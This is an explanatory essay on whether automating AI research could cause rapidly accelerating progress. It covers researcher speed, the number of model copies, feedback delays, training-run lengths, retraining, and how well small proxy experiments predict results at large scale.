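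Yudkowsky guessed that faster thinking can replace a lot of experiments. In the MIRI reply to Chollet, he imagined AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster in a simulated world, with computers to work on but no new physics or biology experiments. He thought they might make progress 50 times as fast, even though they would have to choose less ambitious experiments that finish sooner. For ordinary researchers with processors 1,000 times faster, he guessed that progress would be at most five times as fast.

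In the 30-day project, a 50-fold gain would require cutting the 20 days of waiting to about 14 hours. Yudkowsky gave no calculation to show that this is possible. But he was answering Chollet's claim that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and a much smaller gain would refute that.

### Slow companies and fast ones

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask how badly research would go if researchers were slower and fewer. They compare three imaginary companies, each with total computing power equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

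| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median of a leading AI company | a leading AI company after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a single calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements. The step up to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects at least a tenfold gain, and his best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra researcher time stops being useful right around today's level.

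One explanation Greenblatt considers is that adding people to a large team helps less than adding them to a small one. He allows for this by giving SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp 50 times as many. If progress rises with the number of staff to the power of 0.7 below 4,000 people and 0.3 above, each difference in staffing changes progress by a factor of about three. He also grants that people may need longer than a week to get started, which would make SlowCorp look worse than it should.

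Another explanation is that companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. Cutting a farm's water 100-fold would greatly reduce its wheat harvest, but increasing it 100-fold would hardly help. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much for AI research. The field's computing power grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, so it has not depended on keeping its inputs within a narrow range. Companies also can't hire researchers who work much faster at any salary, so there is no reason to think they already have as much researcher speed as they can use.

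A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected to the evidence from past growth in computing. The commenter argued that progress may depend on experiments close in size to the largest models, and that the number of such experiments did not rise because the models grew along with the supply of chips. Greenblatt replied, with low confidence, that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would sacrifice a little over four years' worth of progress in algorithms.

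The treatment of time is a more serious weakness. A company with 50 years could spend five of them on one training run using 50,000 chips. An automated company with only one calendar year would have to fit the same run into five weeks on 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this difference, along with any trouble SlowCorp would have spreading its runs over 500 million chips. The comparison gives good reason to think that extra thinking makes better use of a fixed amount of computing power, but it leaves out the waiting that limited the gain to 1.5 in the 30-day project.

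### How many copies, and what they are worth

The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its inference compute, the computing power it uses to run trained models. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, the company has 10 million chips and uses a fifth of them to run AI researchers. A researcher at human speed needs a fifth of a chip, so those 2 million chips could run 10 million researchers. At 50 times human speed, each researcher needs about ten chips, so the same chips could run about 200,000. The 50-fold speedup includes a factor of three for working around the clock.

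That leaves 8 million chips for everything else, or 40 for each AI researcher. NormalCorp had 2,500 chips for each employee, and its employees thought 50 times more slowly. The copies could therefore run far fewer experiments for each hour of thought.

A company choosing between more copies and faster ones should generally prefer speed, because parallel researchers duplicate some work. A faster researcher can build on each result before starting the next task. Davidson and Houlden quantify this for a company that replaces every employee with 30 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. They give thinking and experiments equal weight in research and set λ, the exponent for parallel work, at 0.6.

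- Thirty times as many researchers make progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times as fast.
- Thirty times the speed makes progress 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast.
- Both together make progress about 15 times as fast, from 900 times as much thinking.

By this formula, about 290 copies at human speed would match one that thinks 30 times as fast. The formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments, so it has no ceiling like the one in the 30-day project.

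Davidson and Houlden compare this result with the opinions of five AI researchers, who considered the same scenario and expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden convert the average estimate into a tenfold gain for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, the converted average was 28. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, and they note that less capable AI may already have made the easiest improvements by then. These are a few people's guesses about a situation nobody has seen, but all of them are far below 900.

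Copying also avoids most of the computation needed to educate each researcher. Greenblatt imagines that training such an AI takes about 10^28 calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime. Divided among 200,000 copies, that is a twentieth of a human lifetime's calculations each.

But copies share only what the model learned in training. Whatever one copy finds out later reaches the others through written notes or more training, and both take computing power. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots. Greenblatt and Lifland note that an AI could match any individual researcher and still do worse than a group of people with more varied ideas, but they assume that somebody has solved this problem. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, both Claude agents abandoned promising ideas too early. If the model tends to do this, its other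 copies would too.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares the company's Sol model working alone with four agents working in parallel. With four agents, the score rose from 88.8% to 91.9% on a test of command-line work, from 90.4% to 92.2% on a test of finding information on the web, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on a security test. Using four agents thus eliminated between a tenth and a little over a quarter of the failures. The four agents also finished sooner. The tests are short tasks with definite answers, so they are weak evidence of how a large group of agents would do on a research question.

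In the same July announcement, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Its internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), had grown about 22-fold. The company cautioned that these numbers do not measure research progress on their own. A share can't exceed 100%, so coding inference must have started at 1% of research compute or less. The growth is large partly because of that low starting point, and each further increase takes chips away from experiments and training.

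The number of copies at work is still modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each person at work. By comparison, AutomatedCorp has 50 AI researchers for each of NormalCorp's employees, all of them much faster than people. OpenAI's agents also take up their users' time. In the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

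### What delay does to the feedback

Suppose all these difficulties disappear and a company has as many fast researchers as it could want. Their discoveries still have to go into a new model before they produce better researchers. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to the feedback loop. With b for the pace of research without help from AI, his equation is

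dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ

Here x is AI capability, on a scale where each unit increase cuts the cost of a fixed set of research tasks by the same percentage. The term f(x) shrinks as ideas get harder to find. Φ is the help that AI gives, which depends on how capable AI was at an earlier time. The delay is τ (tau).

Burtsev then asks what becomes of a small lead. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a company's AI 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead makes later research more productive, but it also means that the company has already used up some of the easier ideas. Which effect wins depends on the ratio

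R = χ × a / σ

where a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder. Suppose an AI that is 1% more capable could raise research productivity by 2%, three quarters of this gets through, and the 1% advance makes the next improvement 1% harder. R is then 0.75 × 2 / 1 = 1.5. The lead grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

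This is the same threshold as for loop strength. In the research equation with AI labour, a equals λ and σ equals β. If the loop has no losses, R equals λ/β, the returns to research.

The delay does not affect whether the lead grows, but it limits how fast. If v is the current pace of progress and k is the growth rate of the lead, then

k + vσ = vσR × e^(−kτ)

When research is very fast, vσ becomes so large that the k on the left hardly matters. Dividing by vσ leaves 1 = R × e^(−kτ), so k = ln(R)/τ, which means the lead grows by a factor of R in each delay period. If R is 1.5, the lead doubles in about 10 months with a six-month delay and in about 1.7 months with a one-month delay.

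These are the fastest possible rates. The table solves the full equation for slower research, with R at 1.5 and σ at 1.

| Current pace of research | Lead doubles in (6-month delay) | Lead doubles in (1-month delay) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every 8 months | 28 months | 19 months |
| Efficiency doubles every 25 days | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| Unlimited pace | 10 months | 1.7 months |

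Extra researchers help a great deal when research is at its slowest pace. With a six-month delay, speeding research up tenfold shortens the doubling time of the lead from 28 months to 12. After that, even unlimited research shortens it by only two more months, and the company can double its lead much faster only by shortening the delay. Burtsev adds that difficulty coordinating researchers may slow the process before the delay does.

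The delay also prevents growth in the research equation from reaching infinity in finite time, unless the delay shrinks toward zero. During any six months, the AI doing the research is no better than the AI the company had already developed when those months began, so it can make only a finite amount of progress. Growth can still accelerate. Burtsev uses six months as a plausible value but has not measured the delay. Training runs last weeks or months, so the delay can't be shorter than that as long as improvements need a newly trained model.

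Discoveries can also feed back through other companies. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 and each gains another 0.4 from the other's work, their combined R is 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three groups that each have an R below 1 share their results freely and go from human-level to superhuman AI in 2.8 years. Rival blocs with 50% more research effort but weaker sharing take almost 4.5 years.

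### Fast progress without self-amplification

Hiring more people or buying more chips raises v, the pace of progress. In Burtsev's basic model, this leaves R unchanged because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. So the current pace of progress doesn't show whether it is self-amplifying.

He illustrates this with simulations that have a ceiling on capability. He places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superhuman AI 80% of the way. Without help from AI, research reaches the halfway point in 24 years, a figure he chose to match surveys of experts. The highest value of R in each row follows from his formula.

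| Strength of AI's help (a) | Highest R | Years to human level | Further years to superhuman level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 0.5, R stays well below 1, yet superhuman AI arrives 22 years earlier than it would with no help. When a is 3, R rises slightly above 1 for a while and falls back before AI reaches the human level, so observers might never notice that progress had been self-amplifying. R eventually falls below 1 in every case because research gets harder near the ceiling. A new kind of model could raise the ceiling and start the process again.

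A company could also triple its baseline pace without any feedback from AI. It would then reach the human level in 8 years, slightly sooner than a company with a = 6. The two would look about equally successful over those eight years, but the first would need another 24 years to reach the superhuman level, compared with 2.7 for the second.

The dates have little value as forecasts. Burtsev acknowledges that there are no direct estimates of how much AI helps research or how quickly research gets harder, and he picked values that produce different kinds of behaviour. But the distinction doesn't depend on those values. Because of it, neither a steep rise in test scores nor OpenAI's 22-fold increase in the use of agents can establish that R is above 1. Burtsev would look instead at whether each gain in AI's research ability does more to produce the next gain than the previous one did.

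## How long training runs take

Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay between a discovery and the better AI researchers it leads to. The training run is the easiest part of that delay to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In this first stage, a model learns from a huge and varied collection of text, images or sound. Developers then refine it in post-training, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones.

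### Computation divided by chips

The length of a run is the number of calculations it needs divided by the number its chips complete per second. Suppose a run needs 10^26 calculations and uses 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second. At full speed the chips would finish in 23 days, but they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15% to 35% of full speed in pretraining. At 25%, the run would take 93 days. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumes only 5% to 20%, because the model has to write out answers before it can learn from them, and writing uses the chips less fully.

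These are some of the durations in Epoch AI's list of notable models.

| Model | Developer | Published | Calculations | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
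| EXAONE 4.0 | LG | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

Grok 3 needed about 17 times as many calculations as GPT-4 but took slightly less time to train, because xAI used more and faster chips. EXAONE needed less than a hundredth of Grok 3's calculations but took six weeks longer. A company therefore chooses the length of a training run when it decides how many chips to use, whatever the size of the model.

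Pretraining usually takes most of that time. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a schedule for an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on 1,024 chips. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. Pretraining took about 47 days, and the final round of reinforcement learning took about five, including at least a day lost to unstable runs.

Extra chips shorten a run only if they can all work at once, but some training steps have to happen in order. A model learns from its data in batches, each of which slightly changes the model's internal numbers, and the next batch has to start from the changed numbers. Within a batch, the data pass through the model's layers in order. With more chips, each chip does a smaller piece of every step, and moving results between chips takes up a larger share of the time.

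Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that in a three-month run with the technology of the time, moving data would start to slow chips substantially above about 10^28 calculations. A run of more than about 10^31 would be impossible. Both figures come from a theoretical model, since a real test would need millions of chips. Grok 3's run was about thirty times smaller than the first figure, which suggests that xAI could have used more chips and finished sooner. But a shorter deadline also lowers the limits, because the same sequence of steps has to fit into less time. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, would raise the limits, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think both may be hard to achieve.

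### When a later start would win

A company could also get a better model by training for longer on the chips it has. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated when training for longer stops being worthwhile. They imagine a researcher who wants the most computation from a fixed budget by a certain deadline. Starting a month later leaves one month less for training but lets the researcher buy better chips.

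If chips improve at a continuous rate g per year and the run lasts L years, the total computation by the deadline is proportional to L × e^(−gL). The first factor rises with a longer run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, on older chips. The total is largest when L = 1/g. At the 2022 estimate of g = 0.28 for hardware alone, the best run lasts 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because a company largely fixes its training method when the run begins. Including them cut the best length to 1.2 years.

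Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer estimates, in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the money. The continuous growth rates are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. If that continued, they would reach the best length around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029.

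Most of the runs in the table are far shorter than this. One reason is that hardware fails, and errors force developers to discard half-finished work. According to Sevilla and colleagues, when Meta trained its OPT model, failures kept it from running a cluster of 128 machines for more than a day or two at a time. Unpredictable progress also makes it risky to commit chips to one long run.

Under this formula, companies have more reason to shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so today's durations are a poor guide to what they would choose during an intelligence explosion. If only algorithms improve, the best duration, 1/g, is 1.44 times the time their efficiency takes to double. With a doubling every month, the best run would last about six weeks. A company that still trained for three months would end up with a model whose methods were three doublings out of date.

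### The retraining objection

AI systems that do research keep their old abilities until the next training run ends, so sceptics can argue that a cycle can't be shorter than a run. If every run takes 100 days, fewer than four generations fit in a year. With a loop strength of 1.2 and a first gain of 10 units, four generations bring a total gain of about 54 units, which would take 400 days with 100-day runs but four weeks with weekly rounds.

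Forethought replies that each run could be shorter than the last. If the first takes 100 days and each run after that is 20% shorter than the one before, the runs last 100, 80, 64 and 51 days, and the tenth lasts 13. Even an endless series would total 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 days. If each run is 10% shorter, the total is 1,000 days.

But shortening runs leaves less of any gain in training efficiency for improving the model. A company can use the gain to train the same model in less time or a better model in the same time. In Forethought's example, a run initially takes two months and training then becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model.

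On a fixed number of chips, making a run 20% shorter without weakening the model requires a 1.25-fold efficiency gain. If efficiency doubles between generations, a factor of 1.6 remains for improving the model. If efficiency rises only 1.25-fold, the company gets the same model slightly sooner. The 500-day series therefore depends on research remaining productive enough to both shorten runs and improve models. Forethought concedes that keeping r above 1 might rule out runs that keep getting shorter.

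The series can't be endless either. By the thirtieth generation, a run would have to finish in less than four hours, and starting up the machines and moving data between them would probably take up much of that time. But the reply doesn't depend on an endless series. Ten generations would take about 446 days, compared with 1,000 if the runs never became shorter.

### How much delay retraining adds

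Forethought estimated the delay in a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The note starts from a median guess that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. That matches the earlier example with r at 1.2, in which each doubling took 13% less time than the one before.

For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, the training run must also take half as long. That requires one more doubling of efficiency, which the company uses to shorten the run rather than improve the model. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the worked example, the time to mathematical infinity would rise from 31 months to about 37. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace,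 retraining would raise the requirement to two, so it slows the most extreme scenarios the most.

Forethought also ran a simulation in which AI suddenly takes over all the research just after a 100-day training run, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the training chips are then used to search for better algorithms, while the other half keep training the AI. The table shows how many months software takes to become mathematically infinite in this simulation and in a version where every discovery improves the AI immediately.

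| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in this calculation, compared with 20% longer in the first. This calculation assumes that AI takes over research suddenly, so the initial training runs still take as long as they did before. In the first, automation is gradual and the company has time to shorten its runs along the way.

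The simulation is probably too optimistic about training because, despite the note's title, it never starts a model from scratch. Each day's computation adds to everything the AI has already learned, whereas a company that wanted to change its model's basic design might have to start over. The note's text and table also give different figures for the gain after 200 days, one a hundredfold and the other thirteenfold, so the exact months are unreliable. Both calculations assume that chips stay busy as runs get shorter, and Forethought warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they don't.

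The first calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats research and training as separate steps. A company can keep looking for better algorithms while it trains its next model.

In 2025, when training took about three months, Forethought estimated that new leading models came one to two years apart. If a run takes three months of an 18-month cycle, eliminating it would make the cycle only 1.2 times as fast. Laboratories spend much of the remaining time preparing for the run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that they want to be sure they have the right algorithm before using so much computation on it. Faster AI researchers might shorten the preparation, and the training run would then make up a larger share of the cycle.

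### Improving a model that already exists

Some improvements need no new pretraining run but can still take weeks. Developers can give a finished model more reinforcement learning, as the Allen Institute did after releasing Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* reports that the institute continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1. This used about a ninth of the chip time of pretraining but took almost half as many days.

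Better tools around the model can take effect sooner. Developers can write better instructions, connect the model to a web browser or other software, or have several copies work through a problem in stages. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements of this kind, or in the later stages of training, often raised performance by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and a few matched a hundredfold increase. But each of these figures applies to a particular kind of task, so a developer can't multiply them together and expect a general improvement of that size.

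When a model takes less computing power to run, a company can run more copies of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of that gain may come from chips better suited to running agents. A company can use a software gain as soon as it is ready, but the extra copies are no more capable than the old ones.

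These faster routes weaken the claim that a cycle must take at least several months. Whether they can replace large training runs depends on how strong their feedback is. Suppose that better tools and cheaper inference form a loop with a strength of 0.5 and a round of one week. A first gain of 10 units grows to almost 20 within about six weeks and then stalls. The company would get a burst of progress from each new model, then have to wait for the next large run to get another. If the fast loop's strength were above 1, progress could accelerate between large runs, at least until the existing model had little room to improve.

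Forethought also suggests that AI researchers might find a way to build AI without long training, perhaps by designing its workings directly. That would remove the objection, but the idea is speculative because nobody has invented such a method.

### Testing each generation

Neither of Forethought's calculations includes time for testing each new model. In the series of shrinking runs, ten generations take 446 days, or 746 if the developer tests each model for 30 days before using it. With that testing, the endless series no longer has a finite total, because each generation takes at least 30 days however short its training run is. A committee that took a week to approve each model would have the same effect.

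Some tests are quick because the developer can split them among many copies of the model. A test of long, independent work is harder to speed up. For example, the Claude agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days for each research question. Running a hundred such projects at once would give a better sample, but the first result would still take six days plus grading time. Faster models would reduce the time the agents spend working, but not the time spent waiting for experiments or human graders.

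Safety testing raises the same difficulty when a fault appears only in unusual situations or after a model has worked for a long time. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but later training may change how the model behaves. They can also use a new model for their own research while testing continues. Testing then adds nothing to the cycle time, but a model that hasn't been fully tested is helping to build its successor.

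## What small test runs can tell about large models

Researchers use small training runs, called proxy experiments, to test ideas for large models. Testing 100 ideas at full size, at 90 days each, would take almost 25 years. A test with a thousandth of the computation takes about two hours on the same chips, so a company could try all 100 in nine days and put the best ones into a single large run. This works only if the changes that help a small model also help a large one.

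### Fitting a curve and extending it

Researchers usually judge small test runs by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as training uses more computation, so researchers can forecast it in five steps.

1. They train several small models with the same method, using more computation for each, and record the losses.
2. They subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove, since nobody can always know which word comes next.
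3. They check whether each tenfold increase in computation cuts the remaining loss by the same percentage. A regular pattern of this kind is a scaling law.
4. They extend the pattern to the size of the planned model.
5. They do the same for a rival method and compare the two forecasts.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such curves to two language model designs: the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. They estimated the unavoidable loss at 1.9. The remaining loss after C training calculations is 86.2 × C^−0.093 for the transformer and 39.7 × C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

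| Calculations | Remaining loss, transformer | Remaining loss, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.80 | 3.36 |
| 10^17 | 2.26 | 2.88 |
| 10^22 (extrapolated) | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The LSTM's remaining loss is 20% higher than the transformer's at 10^16 calculations and 72% higher at 10^22.

How quickly a method's loss falls with scale can matter more than its result at any one size. Suppose a new method has a loss of 3.0 at 10^16 calculations, which is worse than the transformer's, but its loss falls by 25% with each tenfold increase in calculations. It matches the transformer at 10^17 and reaches a loss of 0.53 at 10^22. A researcher who tested it only at 10^16 would reject it.

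Small runs can't show whether a pattern continues at larger scales. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that researchers have to check this with larger runs, and that calling a pattern a "scaling law" is usually a claim that it would hold in those runs.

### Settings and ladders

Before comparing two methods, researchers have to choose good settings for each. The learning rate is especially important. It controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. The best rate differs between small and large models, and a bad one can make a good method look poor.

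One solution is to find the best rate for several small models and fit a curve to the results. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight rates at each of 11 model widths, using 5% of the recommended amount of data, and used the curve to set the rates for their main experiments.

Small test runs can also help set a large model's learning rate, if the rate is adjusted for size. As *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains, the same learning rate changes a wider model's parameters by a different proportion. Maximal update parameterization keeps that proportion stable by adjusting the parameters' starting values and dividing the learning rate by the width. If the best rate for a narrow model is 0.008, a model 16 times as wide gets 0.0005, without a new search at full size.

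The transfer from small models to large ones is imperfect. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research indicating that it works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large. Formal proofs cover only simple cases, according to *μpscaling small models* (2026). That paper also describes a way to enlarge a trained small model and continue training it. In its experiments, the enlarged models learned faster than models trained from scratch and ended with a lower loss. This method could shorten the large run, but the researchers lacked the chips to try it at the largest sizes.

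Developers check a change in stages with a model ladder, a series of models of increasing size that share one recipe. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) mentions that the Allen Institute for AI published ladders of small models, with recommended settings, for its OLMo 2 model. If each rung uses ten times the computation of the one below, a ladder that stops at a hundredth of the final run's computation uses about 1.1% of it in total. Adding a rung at a tenth raises the total to about 11%, and for a 90-day run that extra rung takes nine days.

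### How often small models pick the right option

*DataDecide* (2025) trained models of several sizes on each of 25 collections of text, then checked whether the small models ranked the collections in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs of collections in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Twenty-five collections make 300 pairs, so these models got about 60 wrong.

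Eight ways of fitting a scaling law gave no better decisions for the same computation. A likely reason is that each fit needs several runs, and noise in any of them can distort the curve. The test was fairly easy because the large models had less than seven times as many parameters as the small ones, so a company that tests ideas at a thousandth of full size has less reason to expect 80% accuracy.

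### Where small runs mislead

Some improvements fade as models grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which removing low-quality text helped small models, but with enough computing power it was best to remove nothing. Patel and Han suggest that the choice of text matters a great deal for a small model because it has little room for what it learns, while a large model has room to spare and, after strict filtering, has so little text left that it must train on the same text dozens of times.

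Other problems appear mainly in large runs. The corrections that training makes to the parameters can grow uncontrollably or shrink to nothing, and the chips can run out of memory. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design went into solving such problems. A small run that would have worked without such a fix shows little or no benefit from it.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Suppose a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins the whole task. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 99% in 90%. Steady improvement at each step looks like a sudden new ability, and tests on small models show almost no sign of it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that small models' scores on standard tests are often noisy or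 no better than chance, and that their loss on general text correlates poorly with later performance.

Finer measurements make small runs better predictors. *DataDecide* found that small runs could predict more than 80% of the comparisons on several standard tests with 0.01% of the large models' computation, if they were scored by the probability the model gave to the correct answer instead of by the number of correct answers. These included tests of general knowledge and short programming problems, which are much easier to score than a week of research.

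Reinforcement learning on long tasks is even harder to test in small runs, because a model learns from its successes and a small model may have none. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs thousands of attempts to produce one useful example. Forethought reports suggestive evidence that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, but it reports no study that measures how the gains change with size. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on every earlier stage of training. The lack of good small-scale tests is a serious gap, since much of the recent improvement in AI came from reinforcement learning.

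### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the transformer's growing advantage is typical of the field's largest gains. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find where that improvement came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced one part of a system at a time to measure its contribution, a method called ablation. They replaced modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss.

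| Modern component | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals inside the model in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser, the rule for updating the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| Method of marking word positions | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, a step in each layer's calculation | 1.17-fold |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate | under 1.05-fold |

The savings from separate improvements do not multiply when the improvements are combined. Gundlach and colleagues expected four changes to the transformer to give a combined saving of 3.55-fold, but measured only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the Model T. Patel and Han's results show a similar shortfall. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12-fold saving and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold saving. Multiplying these would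 give a 44-fold saving, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period. A company that tests ideas one at a time will therefore tend to overestimate their combined saving.

The changes in the ablation study and the switch from LSTMs together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for three other innovations raised the total to a factor of about 76, far short of 22,000.

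Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared the designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the leading models of 2017 gave a 77-fold gap. But old and new transformers improved with size at almost the same rate.

The other large gain came from correcting a scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small models to derive one of the field's best-known forecasts, and advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on making models larger. With 100 times the computation, their rule gives a model about 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, which means roughly ten times each for the same increase. Later studies attributed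 the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's test models. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following Kaplan's rule wasted little computation at 10^20 calculations, but it raised the computation needed 3.7-fold at 2023 levels, about 10^22, and roughly 18-fold at 10^24.

Together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold by 2023, or 11.7 doublings. The two gains that depend on scale account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%. Efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year for models that used ever more computation. For models fixed at 10^16 calculations, the total gain over the same period may be only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues attribute slightly higher rates to the study, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

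These results are also extrapolations from small runs. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Little earlier research existed on how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The 3,360-fold estimate is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every variation they tried.

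The share could even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted a fixed twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7-fold at 10^22 calculations and the other of 20-fold at 10^20. Both studies found that the gain grows with size. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* adds that comparisons understate the gain unless each design is trained on the amount of data that suits it best.

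Scale dependence also complicates estimates of the returns to research, r. If a company trains ever-larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything new, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Anyone who calculates r from the 63% figure credits researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and will expect too much progress from a research loop with a fixed number of chips.

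### If training runs stop growing

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem. Economists usually assume that capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. Doubling A then always doubles C. In the alternative model,

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. The elasticity of capability to algorithms has fallen to zero, so the feedback path through more capable AI researchers has a strength of zero too. If T then doubles to 20, capability jumps to 400 because the better algorithms were already there.

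A company with a fixed number of chips could still enlarge its biggest training run by training for longer or taking chips from experiments. OpenAI's final runs used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024, so taking chips from experiments could give those runs up to ten times as much computing, but only once.

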